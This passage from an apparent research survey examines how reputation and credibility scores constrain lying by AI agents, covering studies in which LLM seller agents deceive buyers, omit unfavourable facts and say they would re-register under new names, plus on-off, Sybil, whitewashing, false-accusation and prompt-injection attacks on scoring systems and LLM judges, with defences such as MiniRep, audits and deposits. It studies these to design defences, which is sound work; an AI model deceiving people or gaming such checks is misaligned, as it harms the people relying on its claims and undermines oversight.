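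A seller that could calculate perfectly would do less harm than these clumsy ones, but it would never lose a star. Suppose misled buyers complain 55% of the time, satisfied buyers complain 5% of the time, and the platform forgives 7.5%. If the seller misleads a share f of its buyers, its complaint rate is 0.55f + 0.05(1 − f). This stays within the band as long as f is no more than

0.025 / (0.55 − 0.05) = 5%

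With the study's settings, the best possible strategy would mislead only 2.3% of buyers. That share rises to 8.8% if misled buyers complain 30% of the time, and to 12.5% if satisfied buyers complain four times as often. The protection fails completely when the rate of complaints about a liar is no higher than the rate the platform forgives.

The calculation uses a single complaint rate for misled buyers, although CARP exists partly because misled buyers complain less about trusted sellers. If the seller in the example has five stars, and its misled buyers complain 4.6 times less often, only 12% of them complain. The seller could then mislead about 36% of its buyers without any penalty. The steeper penalty for highly rated sellers doesn't help, because it multiplies only the complaints above the band, and this seller has none. A platform could reduce this problem by forgiving fewer complaints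 about highly rated sellers, but it would then penalize honest sellers with high ratings for mistaken complaints.

The sellers in these tests also worked alone, and Yang and colleagues leave colluding sellers to future research. Their sellers could not start again under a new name either. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) argue in *Tempting the Agent* that this option would make lost customers a weaker deterrent.

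### When a bad record doesn't cost any sales

CARP automatically sends fewer buyers to sellers with low ratings. When buyers choose sellers themselves, they may not punish dishonest ones at all. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had four GPT-5.1 sellers compete for four GPT-5.1 buyers over 16 rounds. Each buyer had either a big or a small problem but couldn't tell which. An expensive treatment solved both, while a cheap one solved only the small problem. The seller knew what the buyer needed and could provide the cheap treatment while charging for the expensive one.

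In half of the markets, buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, but this made little difference to how honest the sellers were. Sellers with no stated goal planned to give the cheap treatment for a big problem about 6 percentage points less often when buyers could recognise them. Sellers told to maximise their own profit planned to do so almost every time, whether or not buyers could recognise them.

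The sellers had little reason to behave better, because the buyers chose mainly on price and kept returning to sellers that had cheated them. When buyers could recognise profit-maximising sellers, they earned $55 in total over the 16 rounds, compared with $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by never buying anything. In an earlier experiment with human players and nearly the same rules, recognition only reduced this kind of cheating from 73% to 64% and overcharging from 79% to 62%.

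Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, studied public ratings in a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all GPT-4o agents. They ran the market five times, for ten rounds each. A high-quality product costs the seller $4 to make and sells for $8, while a low-quality one costs $2 and sells for $3. A seller can advertise a low-quality product as high-quality and make a $6 profit. The buyer finds out only after paying, loses $4, and can give the seller a bad rating that later buyers will see.

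With ratings alone, about 13% of sales were deceptive (an average of 45.8 out of 357 per run). The buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, including products from badly rated sellers. A bad rating therefore lost a seller no sales, so v in the deterrence condition was zero. Lei and colleagues nevertheless describe the deception as exploitation of a weak reputation system.

The researchers calculate that a seller interested only in profit should have deceived buyers every time. With its budget of $18 per round, it could earn $54 by making nine fakes or $16 by making four honest high-quality products. Surprisingly, 87% of sales were honest. The sellers' instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers, and some sellers may have been protecting a reputation that was in fact worthless.

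Almost the opposite happened under CARP, where sellers had a reputation worth protecting but ignored it until they received a note with instructions. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that these agents respond more to what their prompts emphasise than to their actual payoffs.

### Adding a deposit

Lei and colleagues also ran the market with an optional guarantee, or warrant. A seller that attaches a warrant to a high-quality claim risks $8. Any buyer can challenge the claim for $1 and collects the $8 if it was false. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, the seller expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars from a false claim with a warrant. When p is more than one quarter, this is less than the $4 it would earn from an honest high-quality product.

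With warrants available, deceptive sales fell to 14.0 out of 461.6 per run, or 3%. Sellers could have avoided the risk by selling their fakes without a warrant, since buyers would have bought those too. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) also found that staked claims limited deception by agents in a market with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales. That earlier experiment shares one author with this study.

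The size of the effect among GPT-4o agents is uncertain, because deception in the ratings-only market varied a lot between set-ups. In one variation, sellers could message each other, and the researchers planted news of rising platform fees, a price war or an upcoming debt payment. With ratings alone, deceptive sales averaged 7 to 10 per run, fewer than with warrants in the original market. Adding warrants reduced deceptive sales to zero or one under the news about fees and debts, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 under the news of a price war.

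### What sellers say they would do

Lei and colleagues also interviewed every seller in each round of a ratings-only market and kept the interviews out of the sellers' memories. Each question described a chance to exploit the rating system and offered an exploitative and a compliant answer. The table shows how often sellers chose the exploitative answer.

| Opportunity | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|
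| Sell low quality in the final round | 100% |
| Return under a new identity to erase bad reviews | 63% |
| Sell low quality at the start, before buyers have any ratings | 43% |
| Cut prices to build a high reputation quickly | 23% |
| Cheat while bad ratings are still delayed | 16% |

These answers are weak evidence of what sellers would choose unprompted. In the question about new identities, every seller read that it had collected many bad reviews through fraud, whether or not this was true. An honest newcomer might also cut prices to gain a reputation. The unanimous answer about the final round is easier to interpret, because the question made clear that the seller's reputation was about to disappear.

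The sellers' behavior in these runs suggests that some of the answers were not hypothetical. They listed an average of 132 fakes per run, about 26% of everything they put on sale, and returned under a new identity about 11 times.

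## How can agents game credibility scores?

The sellers that returned to the market under new names could keep cheating without repairing their records. A credibility score covers only one identity, the questions the agent chose to answer and the lies somebody noticed, and an agent can exploit each of these limits. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) sorts attacks by the part of the system they target. Most attacks have a known defence, but nearly every defence also gives honest agents somewhat less influence.

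### Honest until the lie that counts

In an on-off attack, an agent tells the truth until it has a high score, then uses its influence to mislead. The hostile adviser that waited seven weeks to lie about an order worth 20 used this attack on a manufacturer that followed a single adviser. If a group votes instead, the attacker has to outvote the honest agents, and how many honest rounds it needs to do so depends on how the group turns scores into weights.

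Suppose the attacker can answer every question correctly. The honest advisers are right 80% of the time, and all of them are right on the question the attacker plans to lie about. The table shows how many honest rounds the attacker needs before it can outvote them. In the exponential weights column, the attacker and the honest advisers start together, and each honest adviser makes one mistake every five rounds. In the other two columns, the honest advisers already have scores of 0.8.

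| Honest advisers to outvote | Proportional weights | Exponential weights | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Never | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | Never | 10 | 64 |
| 4 | Never | 15 | 256 |

With log-odds weights, each extra opponent multiplies by four the ratio of right to wrong answers an attacker needs for its lie to decide the vote. Proportional weights are the safest here, since no score can exceed 1, but, as described earlier, they give weak agents too much say. An attacker that is right only 80% of the time could never outvote even one honest adviser, so it would have to wait until the advisers disagreed with each other to change the result. The most capable model in the group is therefore also the most dangerous if it turns hostile.

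After its first lie, the attacker can rebuild its score and lie again. To outvote two honest advisers under log-odds weights, it needs 16 new truths before each lie, however often it has lied before, so it can lie in one statement out of 17 for as long as the group lasts. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a malicious agent can similarly exploit four published trust models forever by choosing the right cycle of cooperation and cheating for each. No fixed cycle works forever against a fifth model, called AER, because the agent has to cooperate more in each cycle to regain the same trust. An honest agent that occasionally fails presumably also finds it harder to recover each time.

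Designers can easily miss such attacks. In a seminar talk, *Smart cheaters do prosper*, Kerr (2008) pointed out that researchers often tested reputation systems only on simple agents that cheat at random, rather than ones that save their lies for the right moment. In the paper of the same name, Kerr and Cohen (2009) designed attacks as a motivated cheater would and showed in experiments that cheating could still be profitable. In one attack, a seller delays shipping so that complaints come late, and keeps cheating in the meantime while its old score stands. A group could respond by limiting how many unchecked claims an agent may have open at once, but an honest adviser whose claims take a long time to check would then have to stop making them for weeks.

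Another defence is to cap every agent's weight. With a cap of 2.20, the weight of an agent that is right 90% of the time, a single attacker could not outvote two of the honest advisers above, whose combined weight is 2.77. But if an honest expert who is right 99% of the time disagrees with two such advisers, the cap makes the group follow the advisers, when it should follow the expert with 86% confidence.

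Scores can also fall faster than they rise. In *MiniRep*, the voting method for debating agents, Zhang and colleagues keep a running average of each agent's recent quality that moves 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% of the way towards a better one. An attacker loses its standing quickly and regains it slowly. However, if results were scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, an honest agent that is right 80% of the time would average about 0.52, because each mistake is weighted almost four times as heavily as each success.

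### Choosing easy questions

An agent can also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. The agent doesn't need to lie while it builds its score, so better fact-checking doesn't help.

An adviser to a manufacturer could game its score by commenting only on suppliers that deliver on time in 98% of cases and always predicting that they will. After 100 reports, it has a beta score of about 0.97. A second adviser reports on the doubtful suppliers, gets 75 of 100 predictions right and has a score of about 0.75. The first adviser has told the manufacturer nothing new, but it now has more influence over decisions about the doubtful suppliers than the adviser that has studied them.

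The group could compare each report with what it would have predicted without it, as the influence limiter does. It could also have every agent answer the same questions and judge each answer against the others, as in MiniRep's debates. This prevents agents from picking easy tasks, but ten agents then cover only as many questions as one agent could.

Tomašev and colleagues would replace the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each certifying a particular skill. Someone who needs a legal document translated would look for an agent with a credential for that from a reputable issuer. They also suggest limiting the value of transactions for agents that have earned little trust and supervising those agents more closely, then giving them more freedom as their record improves. An attacker would then have to prove itself at higher stakes before it could do much harm.

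Separate scores for each skill, like separate scores for high and low stakes, leave less evidence for each score. An agent that has told 60 truths and no lies has an overall beta score of 0.98. If the group keeps separate records for five skills at three levels of stakes, the agent has an average of four truths in each, which gives a score of 0.83. An honest agent therefore needs a much longer record to reach the same score, and it has no record when asked about something new. Credentials also depend on the reliability of the bodies that issue them.

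### Starting again under a new name

An agent with a bad enough reputation may find it simplest to abandon its identity and start over with a new one, a tactic known as *whitewashing* (Such, 2013, *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*). Keeping better records of the old identity doesn't prevent this.

The group can make a new identity worth little. Suppose full influence is worth 1 per round to an agent, and a newcomer has none for its first N rounds. An agent that gains G from a lie and then changes its name loses N, so it has a reason to stay honest only if N is greater than G (ignoring any discount for later rounds). To deter the hostile adviser from lying about the order worth 20, the manufacturer would have to ignore every newcomer, including honest ones, for more than 20 weeks.

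In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed that the waste from treating newcomers badly is hard to avoid. They studied a large population in which people meet random partners, sometimes make mistakes and can change their names freely. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established members. They proved that no other stable arrangement could achieve substantially more cooperation.

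Charging for new identities would let the group trust newcomers sooner, but would keep out those who expect to earn little. Another option is to issue each participant one identity that it can never replace. Somebody would then have to verify that applicants are different participants. For AI agents, this would mean verifying that they have different operators, since one operator can start any number of copies of an agent.

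### Many names, one owner

An attacker can also use many identities at once, called Sybil identities, and have them vote together or rate each other highly. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no *symmetric* rule for computing reputation from mutual ratings can resist this. A symmetric rule looks only at the pattern of ratings and treats all participants alike.

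An attacker can create one fake identity for every real agent and have the fakes rate each other exactly as the real agents do. The fake copy of the most trusted agent then has the same position in the pattern of ratings as the original. A symmetric rule, which scores agents only by their position in that pattern, has to give both the same score, so the attacker controls an identity with the highest reputation in the group.

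A rule can resist this by starting from somebody the listener already trusts and measuring how much trust flows from there. If honest agents pass a total of 0.2 to the attacker's identities, no fake identity can receive more than 0.2, no matter how much the fakes recommend each other. But if the group calculates this separately for ten fakes and adds up their votes, they get 2.0, so the group also has to limit their combined trust. Someone also has to choose the starting point, and honest agents get no trust if nobody near that point has dealt with them.

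### What a real registry contains

Since January 2026, agents have been able to build public reputations in registries that follow a standard called ERC-8004. The registries are kept on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorised operators can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers everything in these registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, including about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

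Only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, were ready for use, meaning they had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings included no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid the agent or given it a task. Reviewers might have dealt with the agents without attaching proof, so the researchers also looked for payments. On Base, the blockchain with the most ratings, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there usually receive.

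To find Sybil identities, the researchers traced the money that reviewers use to pay transaction fees. They flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Flagged share of reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Flagged share of ratings | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
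| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of funds is only circumstantial evidence that reviews are fake, because a company that sets up accounts for its real customers could look much the same. But the largest groups of accounts also moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like a program than independent customers. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

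Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study doesn't show whether anybody lost money by relying on these scores, or how often the agents lied. Most ratings concern things like quality, risk or whether an agent responds.

Attackers don't need many identities here, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating and its built-in summary is a plain average. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. If the registry limited ratings to the range from 0 to 100, half of the agents could still get past a threshold of 90 with at most one extra perfect rating. On Base, such a rating costs about 1/259 of the $0.70 that the median agent had received in payments.

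The registry's standard warns that Sybil identities can easily manipulate unfiltered averages, and it leaves the filtering to other services. Xiong and colleagues reply that most of those services don't exist yet. Filtering by label isn't enough either, because reviewers use the label "review" for scores out of 5 as well as scores out of 100.

The researchers recommend that the registry separate reserved names from working agents and define a scale for each label. They say it should use a median or trimmed average, limit each reviewer's contribution, and treat accounts funded from the same source as one reviewer. Each rating should refer to a verifiable payment or task, and ratings with more influence should cost more.

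These changes would make the current attacks much more expensive, but they also have weaknesses. A median ignores extreme ratings whether or not they are true, so an agent that cheats one customer in five could keep a perfect median. An agent's owner could get proof of payment for little more than the fees by paying the agent from a second account and getting the money back. Careful attackers could keep separate votes by funding each account from a different source, while honest customers of one platform would have to share a single vote.

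### False accusations and persuadable judges

An agent can improve its rank by lowering its rivals' scores. Tomašev and colleagues describe clients that give a competitor a real task, falsely report that it failed, and repeat this until the competitor has to leave the market. An agent with 20 good results and no bad ones has a beta score of 0.95, and ten invented failures lower that score to 0.66.

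False accusations do more damage in a system that reacts quickly to negative reports. The same authors propose that an agent whose reputation drops suddenly should lose its permissions at once, to limit the harm it can do if an attacker controls it. A rival that can cause such a drop could use this rule to shut down an honest agent in the middle of a job.

Groups can give less weight to complaints from agents with little reputation of their own. This stops easy accusations from new accounts, but it also lets dishonest agents target newcomers, whose complaints will be ignored. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a dispute procedure instead. The agent doing the work puts down a deposit, and a client that wants to challenge the result has to match it. If the dispute can't be settled automatically, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. This makes it expensive to invent failures, but it also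 discourages clients from reporting real ones if they have little money or doubt the panel's judgement.

When the judge is a language model, an agent can write its answer to influence the judge, and may not need to do good work or recruit friendly reviewers. For instance, it can hide an instruction in the answer telling the judge to approve it, an attack known as *prompt injection*. Agents could also mention their good reputations or claim that everyone else agrees with them. Zhang and colleagues therefore remove the names of agents and models before their verifier reads an answer.

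Some tasks can be checked without a judge who could be persuaded. Tests can check a program, and an agent can provide a cryptographic proof that it ran a particular calculation on particular data, though the proof doesn't show that the data were true. For open-ended work, one option Tomašev and colleagues discuss is to ask several agents for a verdict and reward those in the majority. That makes it harder to corrupt the verdict by persuading one judge, but it brings back the problems of scoring by agreement.

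### How liars fare when there are no facts to check

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) studies an extreme case where agents have almost no evidence except each other's opinions. The agents follow fixed rules and don't use language models. They meet in pairs and discuss how honest a member of the group is. Most agents "blush" in 10% of their lies, which reveals the lie to the listener. Without a blush, listeners judge a statement by the speaker's reputation and by how well it fits what they already believe.

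The researchers ran 100 three-agent simulations for each strategy they tested. Honesty didn't reliably lead to a good reputation. In the runs with ordinary agents, the most honest one told the truth 97% of the time, but its reputation averaged only about 0.65 and was often around 0.9 or around 0.3. The other agents sometimes took it for the liar because it so often said things they didn't believe.

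The least honest agent had a higher average reputation when it always lied (about 0.4) than when it sometimes told the truth (about 0.2). Telling the truth sometimes meant admitting that it was less honest than its listener thought. Listeners believe such admissions because a liar would have no reason to make them, so an agent that always lies avoids the damage to its reputation.

Three more elaborate strategies built on this. Each combined constant lying with a model of what the other agents believed.

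| Strategy | What the liar does | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | Flatters agents, especially those with poor reputations | Highest average reputation in groups of three |
| Dominant | Talks mostly about itself, to the most respected agents | Most often had a reputation above 0.95 |
| Destructive | Attacks its enemies' honesty, and never blushes | Averaged about 0.45 in groups of three, and did best on average in larger ones |

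Flattery worked because agents treat any agent that speaks well of them as a friend and lie in its favour. The destructive agent gained partly by damaging the other agents' reputations, which sometimes fell almost to zero. In groups of four and five, all three strategies still worked, but the gains were smaller.

One agent in the simulation also weakened its listeners' lie detection by repeatedly claiming to be almost perfectly honest. Most listeners at first rejected the claim as a lie, but they judged how surprising a message was by comparing it with the last ten they had heard. After five repetitions, extreme claims no longer stood out, and the liar's reputation started to rise. It rose most with the listener that had trusted it least, though the effect eventually wore off. Talking to honest agents gave listeners some protection, as did tracking what the speaker seemed to believe, which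 let one listener recognise the propaganda and convince the others.

A judge that adjusts its standards to recent messages could have the same weakness. Fixed standards would avoid it, but they would work badly if the group's honest members started to disagree more than before. The exact reputations in this study depend on rules that Enßlin and colleagues chose by hand, so we can't use these results to predict how language models would do. The honest agent's problem is more general, because any score based on agreement can penalize an agent for being right when all the others are wrong.

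### Checking the answer as well as the record

MiniRep combines several of these defences. Zhang and colleagues tested it against seven kinds of attack in groups of ten agents, three of them malicious.

| Attack | What the malicious agents do |
|---|---|
| Random coordinated | All give the same wrong answer, picked at random |
| Optimised coordinated | Look for the wrong answer that would do the most damage |
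| Diverse collusion | Give different responses that support the same wrong conclusion |
| On-off | Answer honestly for 30 tasks, then attack on every task |
| Adaptive | Answer honestly for 30 tasks, after which only some of them attack at a time |
| Arithmetic operator | Change one operation in an honest answer, such as a plus to a minus |
| Boundary value | Change a limit or a constant in an honest answer |

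An on-off attack works because the group looks at the agent's record instead of what it is saying now. MiniRep therefore examines the current answers before it counts any votes. A small language model estimates whether each answer is correct, and the system combines this with how far the answers agree. A second program looks for signs of manipulation, such as instructions aimed at the judge or false claims of consensus. The agent's weight for this one task is then

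current weight = past weight × e^(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk)

where quality and risk both lie between 0 and 1. Further penalties apply to agents that the system has recently found suspicious.

This reduction in weight is meant for cases like the geometry problem in which three trusted liars outvoted seven honest agents. Suppose each liar has five times the past weight of an honest agent, so the liars lead by 15 to 7. If their answers are 0.3 below the median in quality and have a risk of 0.15, the liars' weight falls by 88% and they lose by 1.8 to 7. If the system blocks an answer, the agent's weight falls by a factor of more than 100,000.

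MiniRep also limits how much agents on the same model can count for. If m of them have equal weights, together they count as

1 + 0.15 × (√m − 1)

agents. Three copies count as 1.11 and six as 1.22. In the earlier example, six identical agents that were right 60% of the time outvoted an expert by 2.43 to 2.20. With this cap they would have had 0.49.

The researchers used 100 maths problems from MATH, 100 programming problems from HumanEval Pro, and 100 tasks from GoEmotions, where agents label the emotions in a text. They tested 112 setups, which combined the seven attacks with different mixes of strong and weak models and different choices of malicious agents. The table compares MiniRep with whichever of seven other methods did best in each cell. Those methods include a plain majority vote, beta reputation and EigenTrust.

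| | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| HumanEval Pro | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| GoEmotions, all labels right | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| GoEmotions, with partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

On MATH, MiniRep beat every other method in 84 of the 112 combinations. On the other tasks it had little or no advantage, and without an attack it did slightly worse than a majority vote on programming and on emotions with partial credit.

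Even on MATH, MiniRep's lead comes only partly from resisting attacks. It was already well ahead when all the agents were honest, and the attacks lowered its score by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for beta reputation and 15.5 for a majority vote. Most of its lead over beta reputation therefore seems to come from spotting wrong answers of any kind. MiniRep also needs some good answers to choose from. When all ten agents ran on the weaker models, it scored 35.7% under attack and beta reputation scored 36.0%.

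The on-off attack is a better test of whether checking the current answer helps. On programming problems with seven strong and three weak agents, MiniRep solved 81% or 82% under this attack, depending on which agents were malicious. This was one to three percentage points more than the best other method. Beta reputation solved 75% to 80%, and a majority vote solved only 45% to 48%. Under the adaptive attack, MiniRep did better than the best other method in one of four comparisons, tied with it in two and did worse in one.

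MiniRep rarely identified the attackers. On MATH, its detector flagged about 35% of the corrupted answers and 9% of the others, and on programming problems it flagged about 10% of the corrupted ones. The group did well mostly because weak answers were given less weight, whoever wrote them, so MiniRep filtered out bad answers rather than deterring attackers.

False alarms penalize honest agents, because a flagged agent loses nearly all its weight for at least the next three tasks. If the false alarms on MATH (9%) were spread evenly among honest agents, each could spend up to a quarter of its time with this reduced weight.

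The agents also didn't debate in these tests. Every method received the same answers, which the agents had written separately, so the malicious agents had no chance to persuade the others. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested attackers that know how the screening models work and write their answers to pass the screening.

The cap on shared models requires the system to know which model each agent runs on and to recognise the same agent across tasks. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable because a registry such as ERC-8004 could provide the information. But Xiong and colleagues found that 53% of the agents registered on Ethereum had never linked to a registration file. Operators also write these files themselves, so an attacker that registered three copies of one model as three different models would get the weight of three agents instead of 1.11.

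Truthfully registering its model can also help an attacker. Suppose two honest agents share a model, which caps their combined weight at 1.06. If an attacker with the same past weight joins on that model, the cap rises only to 1.11 and the attacker gets a third of it, leaving the two honest agents with a combined 0.74.

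## How does credibility scoring compare with other ways to reduce lying?

Under credibility scoring, an agent caught lying loses influence in later rounds. This penalty matters little to an agent that is about to leave, and it applies only to lies that somebody eventually discovers. A group can also check claims before acting on them, fine liars or take deposits, pay for reports it cannot check, let a rival argue the other side, or ask agents to report one another. Another option is to tell agents to be honest, but in Yang and colleagues' market this did little unless the instruction warned sellers about complaints.

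No study seems to have tested all of these mechanisms on the same agents and counted the lies under each. The closest is a study of peer reporting, described below, but it recorded which agents the group removed rather than how often agents lied. Any ranking therefore relies on separate experiments that used different agents and different definitions of a lie.

### Checking claims

Adding a few agents that never lie made a group less honest in a simulation reported in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026). The 900 agents follow simple rules and don't use language models. Each is a deceiver, a truth-teller or an investigator, which tells the truth and also gives up some of its payoff to check what others say. Agents tend to copy others that have higher payoffs.

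In the main setting, a deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller but loses 0.15 to an investigator. A truth-teller gains 0.25 against an investigator, because checking lowers only the investigator's payoff. Each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the population cycles among them.

The researchers then fixed some agents as truth-tellers or investigators and watched what the rest did. The table shows the strongest effect in each type of network, with the share of fixed agents that produced it in brackets.

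| Network | Deceivers among the rest, with fixed truth-tellers | Truth-tellers among the rest, with fixed investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 85% (13% fixed) | 66% (29% fixed) |
| A few agents have many connections | 89% (2% fixed) | 74% (1% fixed) |
| Everyone connected to everyone | 70% (30% fixed) | 80% (20% fixed) |

According to Song and colleagues, fixed truth-tellers backfire because they give deceivers a permanent supply of victims. The payoffs suggest another reason, which is that truth-tellers also do better than investigators and so help to drive out the only agents that keep deceivers in check. Fixed investigators can't be driven out, so the other agents can safely be honest without checking anything.

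The investigators in this model never make mistakes, and nobody keeps a credibility score, so the model can't show whether checking works better than scoring. It also includes a penalty for exposed deceivers, which failed to stabilise truth-telling. But under the published formula, a penalty setting of 0.4 reduces a deceiver's loss to an investigator from 0.15 to 0.09, so this failure is little evidence of how real penalties would work.

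Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, used language models to test claim-checking in a game called MixTalk. A sender describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and a receiver tries to work out the truth. The description covers 12 or 24 attributes. The receiver has tools for checking half of them, but can use those tools only two to eight times. The sender loses a little reward for each attribute it mentions and is penalized if a reliable check contradicts it.

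Most senders lied more about attributes that nobody could check. In the 12-attribute games, Grok 4.1 Fast's misstatements, weighted by each attribute's importance to the sender, came to 0.38 on uncheckable attributes and 0.20 on checkable ones. GPT-5 mini's figures were 0.21 and 0.04. GPT-4.1 mini misstated nothing but left out about half of what mattered. Its average payoff as a sender was 0.47, only slightly below Grok's 0.51.

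The researchers then replayed the game with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver, and varied how much the receiver could check. With no checks, false claims of both kinds rose sharply. When the receiver could see the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned, false claims about checkable attributes largely disappeared, but Grok began to leave out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with full checking and least accurate with none.

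This is fairly good evidence that checking makes a language model tell fewer lies, though it comes from a single pair of models. Mentioning an attribute was also free in the version without checks, which gave Grok more occasions to lie and may explain some of the increase.

Omissions remain a problem for checking, as they do for credibility scores. Economic theory offers a partial solution: if checking is easy, a receiver should assume the worst about anything the sender leaves out, which gives the sender a reason to disclose everything except its very worst facts. The receivers in MixTalk hardly assumed the worst. In the 12-attribute games, their estimates of missing attributes were only 0.03 to 0.10 below what they would have expected without any message.

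A group could also give both sides the same information, so there is less to lie about. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over groceries. The seller had a minimum price and the buyer a maximum, and the researchers varied who knew the other side's limit. A language model rated what agents said about their own limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even at their own expense). An agent that kept quiet without misleading anyone would get a 2.

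When only one side knew both limits, that side's average honesty rating was between 1.0 and 1.3 for all five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers were about as dishonest, but buyers were somewhat more honest, at 1.45 to 1.81. The researchers did not rate honesty when both sides knew both limits, so the study can't show whether shared information makes agents more honest or only makes their lies useless.

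Sharing their information would at least not have hurt the better-informed agents. In all five models, they got a smaller part of the gains from trade than when both sides knew everything, so they apparently didn't benefit from lying. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller, for example, got 29% when only it knew both limits and 48% when the buyer knew them too.

Training a model to earn more can make it less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way, its honesty rating fell by 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. The agents remembered nothing from one negotiation to the next, so they had no reputation to protect. Repeating the training with a visible record of past behavior could show whether reputation reduces this effect.

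### Fines and deposits

Checking every claim is expensive, so a group may prefer to check a random sample and fine the liars it finds. If it audits each claim with probability q and fines a liar F, a lie that gains the agent G doesn't pay when

G < q × F

A 10% chance of an audit, with a fine of 45 for lying, deters any lie worth less than 4.5. In the earlier example, reputation deterred the same lies because the agent had an even chance of losing future influence worth 9. But that agent had to expect many more rounds. A fine deters lying just as much in the last round, when the agent has no future influence to lose.

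This assumes that the group can collect the fine. An agent that has left, or that has returned under a new name, can ignore it, so a group that deals with short-lived agents needs to take deposits in advance. The optional warrants in Lei and colleagues' market were deposits of this kind. A language-model agent rarely has money of its own, so its operator would usually have to put up the deposit.

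A deposit is less effective at deterring lies if it covers many claims at once. Suppose an agent has 20 open claims and a single deposit of 45. If it lies in all 20 and the group audits each with a probability of 10%, the agent has an 88% chance of losing its deposit. That costs it 39.5 on average, or about 2 per lie, so lying is profitable if each lie is worth more than that. To prevent this, the group would have to require a separate deposit for each claim.

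Honest agents are also fined when the auditor mistakes a true statement for a lie. With the checker from earlier, which catches 80% of lies and flags 10% of truths, the average fine is 3.6 for a lie and 0.45 for a true statement. The fine now deters only lies worth less than the difference, 3.15, and the group has to pay honest agents at least 0.45 per claim or they will stop making claims.

Fines can also penalize agents for staying silent, which most credibility scores can't do, provided the auditor can prove what the agent knew. In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) studied teams that earn a shared reward for completed tasks, some of which are unsafe. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it, but the team then loses the reward. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent.

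Even fines that make silence unprofitable may not teach a silent team to report. Suppose four agents witness an unsafe task, the team earns 1 if the task goes ahead, and the agents' expected fines for staying silent total 1.5. The team's expected payoff is −0.5 if all four stay silent and 0 if they all report, so they should report.

But suppose the four agents act independently and share one policy, which keeps them silent almost all the time. If training makes each agent report 1% of the time, the team avoids 1% of the fines, or 0.015. A single report stops the task, so the chance that it goes ahead falls by almost 4%, and the team loses 0.039. Training will therefore push the agents back towards silence. In this example, the expected fines would have to exceed 4, rather than 1, before a silent team would learn to report.

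Casheekar and Tangirala tested this with small neural networks that had learned to stay silent before the audits began. Their targets were for fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones to go ahead. With one network for the whole team, none of 48 runs reached both targets when the agents acted independently, but all 48 did when a single random draw decided for the whole team. Putting witnesses of the same task in separate networks lowered the completion rate of unsafe tasks by 34 percentage points compared with random groupings, but only 9 of 48 runs reached both targets.

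The condition G < q × F therefore describes what would be best for an agent, but agents may not learn it in training. Similarly, the sellers in Yang and colleagues' market kept fabricating after it had started to lose them customers. The design of the fine can help, though. In an example with two witnesses, the team no longer gets stuck staying silent if the auditor fines agents only when the unsafe task goes ahead.

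### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Audits need evidence, and some claims will never have any. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed *peer prediction* as a way to reward honest reports in such cases. It scores each report by how well that report predicts what someone else will report.

Suppose two advisers each inspect a few parts from the same supplier. Half of all suppliers are good. An inspection goes well 85% of the time with a good supplier and 45% of the time with a bad one. An adviser whose inspection went well should see a 71% chance that the other's did too. After a poor inspection, that chance is 54%.

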